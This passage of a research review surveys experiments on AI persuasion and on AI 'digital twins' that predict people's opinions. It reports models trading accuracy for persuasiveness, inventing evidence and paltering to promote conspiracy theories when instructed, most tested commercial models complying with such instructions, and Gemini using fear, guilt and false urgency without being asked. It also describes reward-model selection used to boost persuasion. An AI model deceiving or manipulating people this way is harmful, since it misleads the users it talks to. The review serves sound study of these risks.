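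The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues comes closer to a test because the researchers randomly assigned the instructions that led models to make more or fewer claims. But an instruction to use facts can change an argument's structure and tone, not only the number of facts in it. *Just the Facts* varied length and claims more independently. Its concise chatbot used 52% fewer words than the standard version but made only about a third fewer claims. A version told to avoid facts wrote more than the concise one but made fewer than half as many claims.

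Even if claims cause the persuasion, the reason is unclear. Each claim might persuade a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that a particular person finds convincing. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without thinking much about the items.

Liu and colleagues offer a different explanation for their quiz results. Claude used more words of absolute certainty, such as "completely" and "totally", and this statistically accounted for part of its lead. That doesn't explain the lead in the policy conversations, where the AI models used fewer such words than the human persuaders and adjusting for them did not reduce the lead. Confident wording may matter more when people are choosing between two answers to a trivia question than when they are thinking about immigration or tax.

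In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, and the AI led by 6.0 points. This is some evidence against the objection that a contest of facts favours the AI, while people persuade best through stories and listening. However, the persuaders chose their own approach, so those who told stories may have had fewer facts to offer.

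### Asking for money

The fourth experiment tested the canvassers at their own job, charity fundraising. From 2016 to 2023 their firm, AppcoUK, raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors. Eighteen of the firm's canvassers, again paid £140 an hour, competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people to give the charity part of a £1 bonus. Claude had instructions to explain concretely what a donation achieves.

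Compared with a neutral conversation, Claude raised donations by 21.3% of the bonus and the canvassers by 6.6%. The difference was 14.7 percentage points (confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1), or about 15p per person. Claude persuaded somewhat more people to give, but most of its advantage came from donors giving more.

People also rated Claude as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers, although participants may simply have given higher ratings on every measure to whichever had convinced them.

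Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, argues that the researchers overstate this result because decisions about fractions of a pound may differ from ordinary donations. AppcoUK's own figures, which work out at about £36.50 per donor, support this point. Participants had also only just received the bonus money. The experiment shows that the AI's lead extends beyond opinion scales, but canvassers have to persuade people to give much larger sums of their own money.

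### Ten months later

The researchers recontacted participants in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the three opinion experiments rated their views again, a median of ten months after the conversation. The AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI models' lead was 1.5 points, with a confidence interval from 0.5 to 2.4.

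The AI models kept 14% of their original effect and the humans 5%, but this is weak evidence that AI persuasion lasts longer. The human estimate is imprecise, and the remaining effect could be as large as 1.9 points, about a quarter of the original. The researchers also had not preregistered the follow-up, though they analysed it with the same statistical model as before. When participants in the fourth experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they donated.

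### Other people and other settings

All of these conversations were typed, which suits the AI. The debaters wrote 54 words in 95 seconds, or about 34 words a minute, while people normally speak at around 150. Speech would let people make their case several times faster, and it would slow the AI down, because its typical reply takes about two minutes to read aloud. The speed test gives some reason to expect the AI's lead to be much smaller in a meeting or phone call. The experiment's rules also disadvantaged the humans, who could not paste in prepared text or start typing before the other person had replied. A professional answering messages from the public would probably do both.

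Skilled people often persuade others who know and trust them, but the participants here were dealing with strangers. They also did not know whether they were talking to a person, so canvassers gained no advantage from being human. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive, but labelling a stranger's message does not test the effect of a long acquaintance.

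The participants had also agreed to take part, for about £12 an hour. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, sees getting people's attention as the harder part, as do the researchers who ran the petition experiments. The canvassers may have been at a particular disadvantage, because much of their work is stopping strangers who would rather keep walking, and the website had already supplied willing participants.

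Linch guesses that current AI is between a typical person and a typical professional at persuasion in general. That guess and the experimental results can both be right, because Linch's definition of persuasion includes building relationships and shaping mass opinion, which these experiments didn't test. The guess rests mostly on an impression that little AI persuasion is visible, which might have more to do with how people use AI than with how good it is at persuading.

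The most important gap for lobbying is that none of the human persuaders was a lobbyist or a politician. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that politicians, negotiators or experienced salespeople might do better than the people they tested. Debaters train to win over judges in a single session, but a lobbyist may spend years learning what a particular official needs and which colleagues they listen to. A lobbyist could use little of that knowledge in a fourteen-minute text conversation with a stranger.

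## What makes an AI system persuasive, and must it tell the truth?

The AI models that beat debaters and canvassers were told to rely on information, because that strategy had worked best in an earlier study by the same group. Hackenburg and colleagues published that study in *Science* in December 2025. In three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, 19 language models argued with British adults about 707 political issues. The study had 42,357 participants. The published total of 76,977 is higher because it counts people once for each experiment they joined.

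The researchers varied the model, its post-training, its instructions and the information it had about each person. They also had some people read a single message instead of having a conversation. Conversations moved opinion by 9.4 points on average, and the table shows how many points each change added.

| Change | Added effect (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in pre-training | 1.6 | 1.1 to 2.1 |
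| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | 3.5 | 2.9 to 4.1 |
| Reward model added to open models | 2.3 | 1.9 to 2.8 |
| Reward model added to commercial models | 0.6 | 0.2 to 1.1 |
| Training open models to imitate successful conversations | 0.3 | −0.2 to 0.7 |
| Instruction to supply facts instead of a basic instruction to persuade | 2.3 | 1.8 to 2.8 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
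| Conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 2.9 | 1.5 to 4.4 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4.5) | 3.6 | 2.6 to 4.7 |

### Size and training

Larger models were more persuasive, but the benefit of size grows slowly. The smallest, a version of Alibaba's Qwen, moved opinion by 1.2 points. A version of Meta's Llama with about 5,000 times as much computation behind it moved opinion by 8.7. The relationship is roughly logarithmic:

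gain = 1.6 × log₁₀(new computation ÷ old computation),

so a hundredfold increase would add about 3.2 points. GPT-4o gained slightly more than that in seven months, although Hackenburg and colleagues believe its two versions to be the same size. They attribute the gain to post-training, which is plausible, but only OpenAI knows exactly what it changed.

The evidence that size makes a model more persuasive is weaker for leading commercial models. Among models that the researchers post-trained identically, ten times as much computation added 1.8 points. Among models that companies post-trained in their own ways, the estimate was only 0.3 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9. The sizes of several of these models are also partly guesswork. Because the interval includes 1.8, making a leading model bigger might still help about as much as it helps an open one.

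Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to train models specifically to persuade. The method that worked was to generate 12 or 20 possible replies at each turn and send the one that a "reward model" predicted would be most persuasive.

The benefit depends on how much the replies differ and how good the predictions are. If the replies' effects follow a bell curve, choosing the best-scoring one out of 12 gains, on average,

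1.63 × s × r

at that turn, where s is the standard deviation of the replies' true effects and r is the correlation between the predicted and true effects. Having 20 replies to choose from raises 1.63 only to 1.87. If the replies are nearly identical, s is close to zero and even a perfect reward model has nothing to choose between. This may be why the method did much less for commercial models, which Hackenburg and colleagues suspect of giving more uniform replies.

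The study's headline figure, a 51% gain from post-training, is for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Its effect rose from 5.9 points to 9.0, about level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The gain looks large partly because the model started low. For commercial models, the reward model added about 6%. A campaign could therefore bring a free model up to the standard of an older commercial one, but it would need a large collection of conversations with people's opinions recorded before and after, and using a newer commercial model might be simpler.

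Training the open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations had no clear effect. One possible reason is that some conversations succeed because the person is easy to persuade, which a model can't reproduce by copying the persuader's words.

### Facts against psychological techniques

In each conversation, the chatbot received one of eight randomly assigned sets of instructions. The basic set, which told it only to be as persuasive as possible, produced an effect of 8.3 points. The instruction to supply facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, 27% more. A set that let the model mix all the strategies came next, 1.4 points ahead of the basic one, followed by a style drawn from parliamentary debates.

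The more psychological techniques did worse. Telling stories, or pointing out that other people agree, made no difference on average. Appealing to the person's own moral values reduced the effect by 0.8 points. Deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views and listens, reduced it by 1.5 points, even though human canvassers have used it successfully.

These techniques are based partly on the theory that people resist facts that threaten their political identity, so a persuader has to get around that resistance. Hackenburg and colleagues instead point to experiments in which people moved towards new information largely regardless of their starting views. If that is right, a chatbot that listens or tells stories has less time to present evidence. In the third experiment, models with the fact-based instruction made about 22 fact-checkable claims per conversation,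 compared with two for deep canvassing or moral appeals. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and claim density accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasiveness across all versions of the chatbot.

The number of claims a model makes can't fully explain how persuasive it is. In the same experiment, models that appealed to what other people think made 12 claims per conversation, nearly three times as many as models given the basic instruction, but were 0.9 points less persuasive. A claim that most nurses support a policy can be checked, but it gives little reason to think the policy would work.

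The results also don't prove that psychological techniques are weak when people use them. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI may carry them out badly, or that people may find an AI system's sympathy less convincing than a person's. Seven turns with a stranger also leave little time for deep canvassing.

A persuader who supplies many facts also doesn't need to work out what the other person needs to hear. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) describes a task in which persuaders chose what information to reveal about policy proposals. OpenAI's o3 model succeeded with real people by giving them a large amount of information, much of it not tailored to what they were missing. That strategy had worked less well on a simulated target that responded strictly rationally. The human targets tolerated the excess and may have found it persuasive.

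Newer models seem to make even more claims. The chatbot in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) made 2.0 per message, about 2.9 times the average in the *Science* study, with the same persuasion instructions and a subset of the same issues. The newer model is the obvious explanation, although nobody tested the two models side by side.

### Personal details and conversation

Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of using personal information, including a reward model given each person's age, gender, education, politics and reasons for their view. None increased persuasion by more than one point. Some other experiments have found larger effects from personalisation, but in this study instructing the model to use facts had about five times as much effect.

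Conversation mattered more, at least at first. Reading a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people by about 6 points, while talking to the same model moved them by nearly 9. A month later, the effects were 3.2 points for the conversation and 3.0 for the message, though these estimates are too imprecise to rule out a lasting difference of a point or two. Still, a charity hoping to shift opinion before a consultation closes next month might do almost as well with a good leaflet as with a chatbot, if people read the leaflet as attentively as paid participants do.

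### More persuasion, less accuracy

The researchers used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims from 0 to 100. They counted claims rated above 50 as accurate, which came to 81% overall. On a sample of 198 messages, GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers.

Accuracy fell when persuasiveness rose. The newer version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. The reward model made the Llama models 2.3 points more persuasive and 2.2 points less accurate. Imitating successful conversations did not clearly make the models more persuasive, but it made them 4.9 points more accurate.

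Instructing the models to supply facts also made their claims less accurate. The newer GPT-4o made accurate claims 78% of the time under other instructions and 62% under this one. For GPT-4.5, accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in the second experiment and from 82% to 72% in the third. The drop is consistent, but GPT-4.5 scored 12 to 16 points higher in the third experiment than in the second, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact percentages.

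Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how persuasive a chatbot might be if a campaign combined the best model, training and instructions. It would move people by 15.9 points on average, and people who initially disagreed by 26.1 points. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, about 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% for the average chatbot. That is roughly 7 inaccurate claims per conversation instead of 1, and 16 accurate ones instead of 5. A trade association that asked its chatbot for as much evidence as possible could therefore spread false claims without asking for any.

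The false claims were not necessarily what persuaded people. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK AI Security Institute, suggests that models may run out of reliable facts as they make more claims, and then turn to weaker material. In the *Science* study, versions of the chatbot that made more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers adjusted for the total number of claims. The researchers also told one Llama model to use fabricated information, which didn't make it significantly more persuasive. But this was a weak test of lying, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

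### Does truth have an advantage?

If lies don't persuade better than facts, the side with the truth might win more often, because it has more and better evidence to offer. Early research on conspiracy theories was encouraging. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) questioned the conventional view that people hold such beliefs because they want to, which would make evidence nearly useless. After believers discussed the theory with an AI model that offered counter-evidence, they believed it less. The effect lasted at least two months, according to *Scientists trained AI to talk people out of conspiracy theories* (McKay and Trippas, 2024). In a follow-up with nearly 1,000 people, the conversations worked whether participants thought they were talking to a person or to an AI system, which suggests the arguments mattered more than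 who made them (ScienceUpFirst, *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*).

An experiment in which the AI system always argues against conspiracy theories can't show whether truth has an advantage. MIT Sloan reported that the researchers warned the same technology might persuade people to believe in conspiracies.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, to test whether AI can both strengthen and weaken belief in conspiracy theories. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A language model, which was allowed to invent evidence, then argued at random either for or against it. Starting with undecided people made the comparison fair, since committed believers and sceptics differ in many other ways. A fact-checking model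 classified 91% of the theories as false.

In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards they had removed. It lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised it by 13.6 points when it argued in favour, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The ordinary version of GPT-4o had almost the same effect, lowering belief by 12.9 points or raising it by 11.9. It tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations in which it was told to.

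Large shifts in belief were, however, more common when the model argued for the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. Evidence against a theory seems able to convince some people that it is false, while evidence for it more often leaves them thinking it may have some truth to it.

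Participants' impressions of the chatbot did little to protect them from being misled. In the first two experiments, they rated the arguments of the model promoting the theory as stronger and more informative than those of the model arguing against it. Across all four experiments, the average rating was slightly higher for the model arguing for the truth, counting only conversations in which the model followed its instructions.

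### Correcting the record

Everyone who had heard a case for a conspiracy theory then learned that the AI system might have misled them, and had a second conversation in which another model rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief in the theory by 19.2 points and left people 5.8 points less convinced than before they started, though the experiment covered only a few minutes.

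Few corrections in public life would be this good, because the second model had a full transcript of the first conversation and answered each false claim immediately. A newspaper correcting a lobbying campaign's chatbot might publish weeks later, without knowing what the chatbot had told each person, and most of those people might never see the correction.

### Misleading people with true facts

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues kept the ordinary GPT-4o but told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The model lowered belief in the theories by 11.0 points, about as much as before, but raised belief by only 4.6 points when it argued for them. The share of clearly false claims in its arguments for the theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%.

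The instruction worked in two ways. In 14.8% of the conversations in which it should have promoted the theory, the model didn't do so, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. If x is the average effect in the others, then

0.852x − 0.148 × 14.4 = 4.55,

which makes x about 7.8 points, compared with 11.9 without the instruction. Slightly more than half of the reduction therefore came from weaker arguments, and the rest from the model's failure to make the argument at all.

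The remaining 7.8 points are more worrying. Costello and colleagues call this kind of persuasion paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. A model can pick suggestive facts, leave out context or place two facts side by side so people infer a connection. Fact-checking each claim wouldn't catch it. In the first two experiments, where the model was free to lie, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief by about 11 points.

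An accuracy rule would probably weaken an ordinary lobbying campaign much less than it would weaken a conspiracy theory. An opponent of a sugar tax can argue from true facts alone, such as the tax's cost to poor households and its effect on small retailers near a border. The opponent's chatbot could present all of these facts and leave out the tax's effect on children's teeth.

### Four newer models

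In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues randomly assigned participants to four commercial models with their normal safeguards, and again allowed the models to invent evidence.

| Model | Tried to promote the theory when instructed | Share of false claims when promoting | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
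| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in most of the conversations where it was told to promote it, so a developer can evidently build a capable model that resists such instructions. The other three developers had not done so. Claude raised belief the most, and the proportion of its claims that were false was less than half of Gemini's. The models differ in other ways too, but this is further evidence that a persuasive model doesn't have to lie constantly.

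These three models also argued effectively against the theories, lowering belief by 17 to 25 points. Gemini was better at arguing against the theories, Claude was better at arguing for them, and Grok was about equally good at both.

Participants also wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. Debunking the theory affected these posts much more than promoting it did. After a model argued against the theory, the share of people who would publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would publish one opposing it rose by 22. When Claude and Grok promoted the theory, the share who would publish a supportive post rose by less than 9 points for each model, and neither increase was statistically significant.

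So a campaign that wants people to speak up may change their minds without getting them to repeat its message in public. But the posts were imaginary, and people may hesitate to share a conspiracy theory because it would embarrass them. Opposing a new bus lane carries no such stigma, so embarrassment may not stop people from sharing misleading arguments about ordinary policies.

Truth might also matter more when people can compare an argument with what they already know. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI persuaders argued for true or false answers to questions. They succeeded 82% of the time with true answers and 60% with false ones in participants' first trials, but 81% and 78% in the final trials, so true answers lost most of their advantage. In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, by contrast, people became harder to deceive as they went on.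 It is therefore unclear whether experience with a misleading chatbot makes people better or worse at resisting it.

### Do manipulative techniques work?

An AI system can also mislead people by frightening them, making them feel guilty or rushing them. Akbulut and colleagues tested how often Google's Gemini 3 Pro uses these techniques and, separately, whether the techniques work. They studied 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, who considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. The researchers told one version of the model to manipulate people and told another not to deceive them. A control group read one-sided cards.

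In the policy conversations, another AI model checked the replies for eight techniques: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, attacks on other groups, false promises, social pressure, false urgency, and attempts to make people doubt either their surroundings or their own perceptions. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model with manipulative instructions and in 8.8% of replies from the other model, even though nobody had asked it to use them.

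The model with manipulative instructions used these techniques more than three times as often, but it was not significantly better at changing opinions on policy or getting people to agree to sign a petition. Both versions did better than the cards on those measures. Because Akbulut and colleagues assigned the instructions at random, this is fairly good evidence that manipulation does not make a model much more persuasive in a policy debate. A small effect could have gone undetected, since each comparison probably had several hundred people per group rather than thousands.

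Manipulation seems to have helped more on other subjects. The manipulative version was better at strengthening the views of people who already leaned its way in the investment task, and at getting people to switch sides in the supplement task. The model without manipulative instructions did worse than the cards at strengthening people's preference for a supplement, perhaps because Gemini's safeguards on health made it dull to talk to. Participants rated it as more repetitive and less knowledgeable in that task than in the others.

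Success also varied by technique. In policy conversations, people were less likely to change their beliefs when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it attacked other groups or tried to make the person doubt their surroundings. None of the techniques was significantly correlated with signing a petition or donating. These are correlations, and the cause may run the other way. A model might appeal to guilt because someone is already refusing to change their mind, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it helped a little.

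The results also varied by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while most comparisons between the UK and the US showed no clear difference. On policy, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their existing views but more likely to agree to sign a petition or give money. A company that used British or American results to predict how a chatbot would affect a campaign in Delhi could therefore be badly wrong.

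## How well can AI predict what a particular person thinks?

A campaign that can't rely on results from another country could test its messages on the people it wants to reach, or on an AI model of those people, which is quicker and cheaper. Whether such a model is good enough depends on whether the campaign wants to predict a population's average, the effect of a message, or one person's answers. For example, a tenants' union campaigning for a rent cap might want to know what share of the city supports the cap, which of two leaflets would raise that share more, or what the landlord at 14 Mill Road thinks of the cap.

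Success at one of these tasks can easily look like success at another. If 70% of the city's residents support the cap, a program that always answers "support" is correct for 70% of residents without using any information about them.

### How researchers build the models

In a demographic prompt, a researcher describes a person, such as a 45-year-old Republican from Ohio who goes to church every week, and asks a language model how that person would answer a question. A thousand such descriptions, matching the population's demographic proportions, make a synthetic sample. This requires no training and no new survey.

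A digital twin needs data from one real person. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) describes Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of 2,058 people who each answered 500 questions. Researchers put a person's answers into the prompt and have the model predict that person's answers to 88 withheld questions.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) also used interviews in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI voice interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on current issues. The researchers put the transcripts, averaging about 6,500 words, into the prompt. They first released the study in 2024 and revised it in November 2026, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for the simulations.

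Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it on people's recorded answers. It predicts a person's answer to a question best when the training data include other people's answers to that question. But someone has to run a real survey first to collect those answers, which removes much of the saving from using a model.

### Predicting the average

In an early test of simulated survey respondents, Argyle and colleagues (2023) gave a language model descriptions of thousands of participants in the American National Election Studies and had it predict how each had voted. The predictions matched 90% of the real votes, according to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* But party loyalty makes American votes unusually easy to predict, and the model's training data may have included information about past elections. Bisbee and colleagues (2024) later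 found that simulated answers varied far less than real ones, and that the same prompt gave different results over three months.

Verasight, a survey company, tested AI on results it could not have memorized by forecasting 14 Senate races five weeks before the November 2026 midterms. It drew 1,000 personas per state from a population model that it had adjusted to the 2024 election results. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol then estimated how likely each persona was to vote for each party. The forecasts missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points (a root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight), compared with 6.4 points for polling averages from the same day. They picked 9 of the 14 winners, one fewer than the polls.

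Much of that error came from a lean towards the Republicans, of 5.7 points for the synthetic forecasts and 3.8 for the polls. Taking out the lean leaves

√(8.3² − 5.7²) ≈ 6.0 and √(6.4² − 3.8²) ≈ 5.1,

so the synthetic voters were only slightly worse than polls at telling one state from another. With 14 races, that difference could easily be luck. Verasight also sells surveys of real people and so had an interest in the polls winning. On the other hand, the synthetic forecasts started from real election results, and a campaign about a new pesticide rule would have no earlier vote to start from.

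The Pew Research Center's results were less favourable. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith and colleagues, 2026) found that synthetic respondents exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal. Verasight's personas made differences between groups too small. The results may conflict because Verasight asked for probabilities. A model that has to pick a single answer for each persona may give every member of a group that group's most typical answer.

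### Scoring a twin against the person

A twin can't fairly be expected to agree with a person more often than that person agrees with themselves. People misread questions, change their minds or never had a firm view. Researchers therefore often report normalised accuracy:

normalised accuracy = twin's agreement with the person ÷ person's agreement with their own earlier answers.

Park and colleagues had participants retake the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, after two weeks. Participants gave the same answer 79.5% of the time. AI twins built from both the interview and other survey answers matched participants' original answers 72.8% of the time. Dividing that by participants' own consistency gives a normalised accuracy of about 0.92 (72.8 ÷ 79.5).

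A high normalised accuracy is easier to get than it seems. A method that predicts the sample's most common answer to each question for everyone is right 59.3% of the time. That gives it a normalised accuracy of 0.75, even though it can't tell any two people apart. The last column of the table shows how far each kind of model closes the gap between that method and how consistently people repeat their own answers.

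| Method | Accuracy | Normalised accuracy | Share of distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| Demographic prompt | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
| Fine-tuned model with interview and survey answers | 75.2% | 0.95 | 79% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 | 100% |

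By this measure, demographic prompts are almost useless for predicting what an individual thinks, even with a leading model of late 2026, while interviews and surveys help a great deal. Shorter interviews might work nearly as well. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

Adding interview and survey answers did not improve predictions of behaviour. Participants also played five economic games for real money, including one where they decided how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the error in predicting their choices was 0.29 for AI twins given the interview and survey answers, 0.27 for demographic prompts, and 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone. A twin that predicts a person's opinions well may therefore not predict whether that person will donate to a campaign.

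### Unfamiliar questions

The General Social Survey is a favourable test for a digital twin because people often discuss the same topics elsewhere. Park and colleagues removed questions that duplicated the interview, but the interviews still contained the answer to about one question in ten and enough information to infer the answer to about four in ten.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) set a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the people whose answers make up Twin-2K-500 to take part in 19 new preregistered studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to political donors, and gave the same questions to their digital twins, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The studies measured 164 outcomes, and 1,784 people took part.

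| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None, with answers at random | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None, with answers from GPT-4.1 | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Accuracy here measures how close an AI twin's answer is to the person's. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one step out of six and scores 0.83. Random answers already score 0.629, so the twins' score of 0.748 is much less impressive than it looks. Twins given all the additional survey answers scored only 0.002 higher than twins given just demographic facts, a difference that could be due to chance.

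The correlation measures whether people who score higher than others have twins that also score higher. A correlation of 0.20 is weak because it means the twins account for about 4% (0.20 squared) of the variation between people. The correlation was even lower on political questions.

Giving digital twins richer data improved the correlation between their answers and people's actual answers, but it didn't make the twins more accurate. Peng and colleagues use an example to explain how. Suppose two people with similar demographics would answer 2 and 4. Twins with only demographic facts answer 3 for both and are off by one each time. Twins with the full data might answer 3 and 5, which is still off by one each time but puts the two people in the right order.

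Peng and colleagues identified five distortions:

1. Insufficient individuation: the twins were too alike. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to those of a model with no personal information than to those of the real person.
2. Stereotyping: the twins relied heavily on demographics. Those of liberal participants, for example, exaggerated liberals' support for regulating hidden fees.
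3. Representation bias: the twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.
4. Ideological bias: the twins were more willing than people to pay taxes for healthcare and more favourable to regulating fees, but also more accepting of hiring algorithms and targeted advertising.
5. Hyper-rationality: the twins knew too much and reasoned too well. On questions about surcharges, they were far more accurate than the people they were meant to imitate.

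A hotel association that used such twins to gauge opinion on a ban on hidden fees would probably overestimate both public support for the ban and how well the public understands the fees.

Changing the model helped little. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 they had fine-tuned on Twin-2K-500, but the best correlation, 0.23, came from ordinary GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned down. They also tried Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama trained to predict human behaviour. It did worse than GPT-4.1, possibly because the underlying Llama model is weaker or because the prompts differed from Centaur's training. Centaur's developers had claimed that it could simulate behaviour in any experiment that can be put into words. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) reports that this claim had already drawn criticism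 of their methods.

People's answers may be partly unpredictable from such data. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional statistical model on the same personal information plus up to 650 people's real answers to each new question. The correlation between its predictions and people's actual answers stayed below 0.29. The digital twins were given none of those answers but did about as well as the model trained on 180 people's, so they used weakly predictive information fairly well.

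### Are newer twins better?

Peng and colleagues' paper appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026. That September, Gupta (2026) reported for Science News, in *AI agents aren't ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, that twins do not yet replicate the views of the people they model. Two months later, the revised study by Park and colleagues was more encouraging. Given only demographic facts, Claude Opus 5.5 clearly showed the first distortion, agreeing with a generic simulation of no particular person 75% of the time and with the actual person 61% of the time. Given the interview and survey answers, it agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the generic simulation 64%. The richer data also roughly halved most of the other distortions measured, but not hyper-rationality in the economic games.

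The difference between the two studies probably has more to do with the questions they asked than with the models they used. Park and colleagues' twins did well on attitudes close to those people had already described and badly on the games, while Peng and colleagues asked mostly about new situations. The newer model may explain part of the difference, but Gemini 3 Pro was also new when Peng and colleagues tried it, and it didn't help.

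A smaller study tested this distinction directly. Huxiu's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, describes how researchers from MIT and elsewhere interviewed 54 people about universal healthcare, public surveillance and denser housing. The best model inferred people's current beliefs correctly 78% of the time. For predicting how people would respond to a new hypothetical situation, the best model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was right 69% of the time. When people were asked again two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 86% of the time. Interviews raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new situations from 40% to 63%, but longer ones did not always help more, and the accuracy of one version of Alibaba's Qwen fell from 62% to 59% as it received more rounds of interview.

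Giving a model only the relevant information about a person may work better than giving it more. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), a small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 nano, predicted 57% of answers exactly when it received everything a person had said in the survey, and 62% when it received only the parts relevant to the question, though these were again the familiar questions of Twin-2K-500. Another test, *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), had models infer personality from people's writing. Many of the models had low average errors simply because their estimates stayed close to what is typical of the population.

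### Predicting the effect of a message

Researchers predict a message's effect by running a survey experiment on simulated people. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) tested this method on 70 survey experiments with representative samples of Americans. GPT-4's predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real effects, which matched or beat human forecasters. The later version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, appeared in *Nature* in 2026 and covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. Many of the experiments came out after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model can't have memorised all the results.

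This is much better than the correlation of 0.20 for individuals, but the task is easier than the one a campaign would face. The 70 experiments covered many subjects and kinds of treatment, and a model can do well across them by predicting which kinds of treatment are generally strong. A campaign choosing among ten drafts for the same cause compares messages whose effects may differ by only a point or two, and the correlation within such a set could be much lower.

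Models are also poor at predicting the size of an effect. In the five published experiments that Park and colleagues repeated, twins with interview and survey data exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 4.9, and demographic prompts exaggerated them by 8.2. The number of people needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so a campaign that used a prediction 4.9 times too large to plan a real test would recruit only about 1/24 of the people it needed. The predicted and real effects correlated at 0.92, but with only five experiments the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.99.

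Sometimes the model is even wrong about which choices an intervention will affect. In one of Peng and colleagues' studies, people were more likely to choose a green energy plan when it was the default, but a default had no effect on their choices about organ donation. Their digital twins showed the opposite pattern. The effect of defaults on organ donation is a well-known published finding, so the twins were probably reproducing the literature instead of predicting the participants' choices. Reminders about accuracy also made the twins more selective about which entertaining headlines they would share, as earlier research would suggest, but had no such effect on the participants. A model predicting responses to a genuinely new campaign message would have no literature to draw on.

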